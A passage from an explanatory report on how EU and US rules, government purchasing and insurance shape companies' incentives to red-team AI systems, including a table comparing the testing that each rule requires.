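More companies will come under the Act's rules for high-risk systems, which include those that screen job applicants, assess people's creditworthiness or set the price of life insurance. *Article 15* of the Act requires such systems to resist attempts to exploit their weaknesses and, where appropriate, to have measures against poisoning, evasion and attacks on confidentiality. It doesn't mention red teaming or any other way of checking that the measures work. Still, it's hard to see how a company could be confident in them without trying some attacks.

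The EU AI Act's high-risk rules were due to apply to most uses from August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act because late technical standards and slow preparations in member states had made compliance harder than expected. The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as recruitment and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products such as medical devices and lifts. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that these dates are fixed, whether or not the standards are ready.

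That leaves companies unsure what they will have to do. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that only one of the standards requested for high-risk systems, the one on quality management, had appeared. A company that hires a team now could find that the eventual standard requires different evidence. Companies also have a reason to release systems early, because a system on the market before the relevant date is generally exempt until its design changes significantly.

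The high-risk category leaves out many systems that an AI red team would want to test. A bank's loan model is high-risk, but its fraud model normally isn't, because the Act exempts systems that detect financial fraud from the category for credit assessment. An ordinary customer service chatbot isn't high-risk either.

One new prohibition may produce some adversarial testing sooner. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people without their consent. The ban also covers systems that weren't meant to do this, if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. The safeguards must account for foreseeable attempts to get around them, so providers of image generators have good reason to make those attempts first. This testing is narrow and doesn't cover stolen data or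 hijacked agents.

### State laws and government buyers in the US

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, applies to developers of models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train. Those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must publish and follow a framework for assessing catastrophic risks, and explain how they use outside evaluators. The law doesn't require adversarial tests or an in-house red team. New York passed a similar law, the RAISE Act, which is due to take effect in January 2027.

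Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, also in effect since January 2026, bans a few uses of AI, such as systems intended to encourage self-harm. A company that finds its own violation through testing, including red-team testing, can use that discovery as a defence. The law doesn't require anyone to test, but it removes one reason not to, since a company might otherwise worry that a record of its flaws would help the other side in court.

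Federal agencies are customers as well as regulators. A 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office, M-25-21, requires agencies to test "high-impact" AI before they use it, for example in decisions about benefits or medical care. Agencies can pass some of this work on to suppliers through their contracts. The tests should reflect real use, which may or may not include a deliberate attack. So far, government purchasing has done less to encourage AI red teaming than FedRAMP did to encourage penetration testing.

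| Requirement | Whom it binds | Testing it calls for | In-house team? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of the largest general-purpose models | Adversarial testing | No |
| EU code of practice, safety chapter | Developers of those models that sign it | Outside evaluation, with two exceptions | No, it favours outsiders |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 (from December 2027 or August 2028) | Providers of high-risk systems | Measures against attacks, but no named test | No |
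| EU ban on abusive images | Providers of systems that could generate them | Safeguards that withstand foreseeable misuse | No |
| EU threat-led penetration testing | Selected financial firms | Red-team attacks on critical live systems, which may include AI | No, the largest banks must use outsiders |
| California's frontier AI law | Developers of the largest models | A published framework for assessing catastrophic risk | No |
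| Texas's AI law | Companies that develop or use AI in the state | None, but testing can provide a defence | No |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | Federal agencies | Tests of high-impact AI before use | No |

None of these rules requires a company to have an AI red team. A developer of large models will probably want one anyway, because it has to test each new model and may not want to show unreleased work to outsiders. For most other companies, an outside test will be the cheapest way to comply. That may be reasonable, but some will buy the least demanding test available, like the online shopping company in China that tested to the regulatory minimum.

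### What insurers ask for

Insurers could encourage testing by charging less to companies that do it. They benefit directly from fewer attacks, and they can act without waiting for new laws. Insurers that cover ordinary cyberattacks already ask applicants about their security measures, and some ask about penetration tests.

Insurance can also discourage testing. If a policy would pay $15 million of the company's $20 million loss, and the premium is the same whether or not the company tests its AI, the $100,000 outside test saves the company only $75,000. The insurer would get most of the benefit, so the company doesn't buy the test.

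That may be a common situation. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company estimates that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI is in conventional policies that don't mention it, and that the risk is largely unpriced, according to PYMNTS. The company sells AI insurance, so it has an interest in saying this, and some people in the industry consider its warnings overblown. But RAND's *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also found a fragmented market, in which some insurers exclude AI, some explicitly cover it and others don't mention it.

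Insurers that cover AI explicitly are more demanding. They often base a policy on simulated tests of how likely the system is to make errors, which Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* describes as a de facto audit. Mondaq's *Insuring AI* says that specialist insurers want evidence such as testing protocols and monitoring records, and that some combine cover with an independent evaluation of the model. These requirements again favour outside tests. They also concern errors at least as much as attacks, so a model could pass without anyone having tried to poison its training data.

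Insurance cover for AI errors is still small. Munich Re offers a policy with a limit of up to $50 million, which might suit the company in the example but is far less than the liabilities of a leading AI developer.

Three other insurers, AIG, WR Berkley and Great American, have asked US state regulators for permission to exclude AI claims from standard liability policies, though AIG said it had no immediate plans to do so. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, has published forms that exclude generative AI, according to aicentral's *The coverage gap*. A company that loses its cover has to bear the whole $20 million loss itself. The outside test then becomes worth buying again, but a red team of its own still isn't worth paying for.
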